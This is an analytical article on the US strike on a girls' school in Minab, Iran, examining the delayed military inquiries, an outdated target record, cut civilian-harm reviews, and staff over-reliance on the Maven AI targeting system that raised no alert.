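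On 11 March The New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault. An American official and a person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post that the initial investigation appeared to point to the same conclusion. On the same day *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) attributed the deaths to a military "targeting error". Hegseth then announced a full investigation under a general from outside Central Command. On 19 May Cooper told Congress that this investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026).

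The general had submitted a first version in April to Central Command, which had ordered both the investigation and the strike. Cohen reported for CNN in July, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the command had kept it since then and let only a handful of officers see the interviews, even though the contents could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets. His sources also said that nobody had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. The first two stages are mainly meant to establish whether the weapon hit its intended target, and at Minab it apparently did.

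An American official gave Cohen a different reason, saying that the independent investigation had replaced the missing stage and that the delay came from failures going back years. Cohen's sources suspected damage control. In 2025 a DIA assessment of the same type had contradicted Trump's claim that American bombs had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. Whatever the motive in this case, that episode gives analysts a reason not to volunteer a thorough review.

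In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers meant to delay publishing the report until after the elections at the earliest. The House version of the unfinished defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also calls for its release. No version of the report appears to have been made public by early December. By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility for the 2021 Kabul strike and explained its operations in less than a month.

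The only official finding made public comes from the United Nations, whose fact-finding mission on Iran concluded in September that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another the same day in Lamerd were indiscriminate attacks, and therefore war crimes. Reasonable grounds is a lower standard than a criminal conviction would require, and the mission's report is not binding. Its point about feasibility is hard to dispute, though, because the school's own website had the information needed to correct the record.

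### Did the software choose the school?

Nothing published suggests that the target originated with Maven. The false label predated both the war and Central Command's use of Maven. A former senior defense official told The Washington Post that he would be surprised if the facility had not already been on a list. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

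People involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that staff fed the Minab site into Maven with its uncorrected classification, along with other potential targets, and that it emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day.

The choice of day may have mattered as much as the label. Iran closed its schools on the morning of the strike, so the building would probably have been empty a day later. Minab's place on the first day's target list therefore helps to explain why so many children died. Maven's ranking might have put it there. The planners might equally have done so, because they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond and had placed the Guard's naval division high among their priorities. The Pentagon has the records that would settle this, including the order in which Maven listed the first day's targets and any changes people made to it.

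### The record that nobody corrected

The evidence that people failed to update the record is much stronger. It comes from several news organisations and matches the satellite pictures. Military experts told Albergotti that planners would have removed the site from the target list if anyone had identified it as a school. But almost all the inside accounts rely on unnamed officials, some of whom may be sources for more than one story.

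"Human error" covers very different acts. One analyst put a correct observation where targeting staff would not find it. An agency left an entry unchanged for years. According to Cohen, CNN's sources said that senior commanders, for the sake of "expediency", had bypassed warnings in critical databases that the intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. The first two are lapses of the kind that any large bureaucracy produces, but bypassing the warnings was a decision.

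Cohen's account is hard to reconcile with Albergotti's, in which reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military. Both could be right if the warnings reached senior commanders but not the people examining individual sites. The warnings may also have been so common that they carried little weight. If hundreds of entries had warnings, heeding them would have meant dropping much of the first day's list, and the White House wanted an overwhelming assault.

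### The checks that dropped out

Officials who took part in the investigation told Bloomberg that the order for that assault left less time to finalise targets. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. The officials attributed the lack of one partly to the cuts in civilian-harm staff and partly to a decision not to involve the team in planning.

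Staffing alone could have prevented a full review of the first day's 1,000 targets. At half an hour per site and ten hours a day, Central Command's original team of ten would have needed five days to review them all, and the one specialist who remained would have needed fifty.

The officials think it is unclear whether a review would have raised questions about Minab. A review probably would have, since such reviews include mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, and a search of public sources would have found the school. But speed and staffing do not fully explain the mistake, because the record was already wrong in 2019, when there was no time pressure. Wes Bryant, formerly of the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the centre's work on updating the no-strike lists. He also said it was well known before the cuts that the list was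 out of date.

The school became a target because of an old record, and nobody caught the mistake in time because the work was rushed and staff were missing. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, thinks the haste is the harder part to excuse. She told Bloomberg that rushing to hit targets planned in advance is not the same as responding to an attack, "especially when the operations are launched by choice".

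### Trust in a screen that raised no alarm

Albergotti's sources blame people rather than AI, and they are probably right about the origin of the error. He also says AI would be unlikely to make such a mistake, because software can compare old and new satellite pictures and search far more text than a person can. This is plausible but untested. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence, according to a general's remarks to Defense One, cited by Military Times. That program was older and may have done a different task. Central Command also did not use AI in the way Albergotti's claim assumes. He writes that reviewers who noticed an anomaly could send the site for computer analysis of changes in the imagery, so the software would check a site only after a person had doubted it.

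Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence behind a target. The officials could not explain where this expectation came from. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but added that users of such tools often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract.

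If the officials are right, this was a form of automation bias that the experiments on cadets could not measure. Staff took the absence of an alert as evidence that the record was sound, rather than following a wrong alert. A person who approves a target after Maven has raised no objection can honestly believe that the target has been checked twice, although the software never checked it. Blaming only the person who failed to update the record overlooks this belief, which staff will still hold when another record is out of date.

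Maven's design may encourage planners to believe that the data they see is current. It merges more than 150 data inputs into one picture, where an entry that nobody has updated for ten years can appear beside a drone image taken the same morning. A planner who had to open eight or nine separate programs would at least have known where each fact came from. How clearly the screen showed the age of the Minab record is not public.

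But separate systems also hid the analyst's 2019 note. If it had reached Maven with the other inputs, somebody might have seen it next to the target. Merging data can reveal a contradiction, but only if the data include the contradicting evidence and the software or a person looks for it.

After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for disqualifying factors and for inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies but gave no numbers. The addition suggests that such a check was feasible before the war. It might not have prevented the strike on the school, because the function, as described, only reviews the existing intelligence, and the database contained no mention of a school. Detecting the school would have required outside evidence, such as recent imagery or public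 websites. The function also gives users more reason to assume that Maven will warn them of errors.

### What outside analysts concluded

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's founding director, told The Washington Post that feeding current and accurate information into a model had always been the biggest challenge, and that more pressure for targets requires more checks on the targets that staff nominate. He also warned of "short-circuiting critical human review" in Albergotti's article.

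CSET drew a more optimistic conclusion. It cites media reports that Maven was key to sustaining the campaign's high tempo, and recommends similar software for resupplying artillery and for planning daily air sorties, which now takes 72 hours. It says the main obstacle is access to data, much of which is in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. The Minab strike partly supports this, because the correct information was in an unconnected file. But connecting the files would also have spread the false entry faster, and someone would still have had to decide which record was right.

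British analysts were more concerned with rules. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), written four weeks after the strike, distinguishes what such systems can do from the procedures for using them. It considers a binding international agreement unlikely soon and argues that armed forces should write rules against over-reliance because hitting the wrong targets does not help them. Nilza Amaral, who heads research at the institute's Global Governance and Security Centre, feared that approval could become "a mere formality". The evidence from Minab suggests a slightly different problem, in which several people may each have reviewed the target properly by the standards of their own step but still relied on the same old entry.

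An ally might have noticed the error. The target lists drew heavily on Israeli intelligence, according to The Washington Post, but two Israeli officials said nobody had discussed or cross-checked this target with the Israeli military. NATO's practice of letting each government review the targets assigned to its own aircraft would not have applied, because the missile was American.

Ukrainian drone makers recognised this kind of failure. Ihor Matviyuk of Aero Center, who had no inside knowledge of the strike, told Military Times that it almost certainly hit coordinates somebody had supplied, and that the main problem was having a military site so close to a school.
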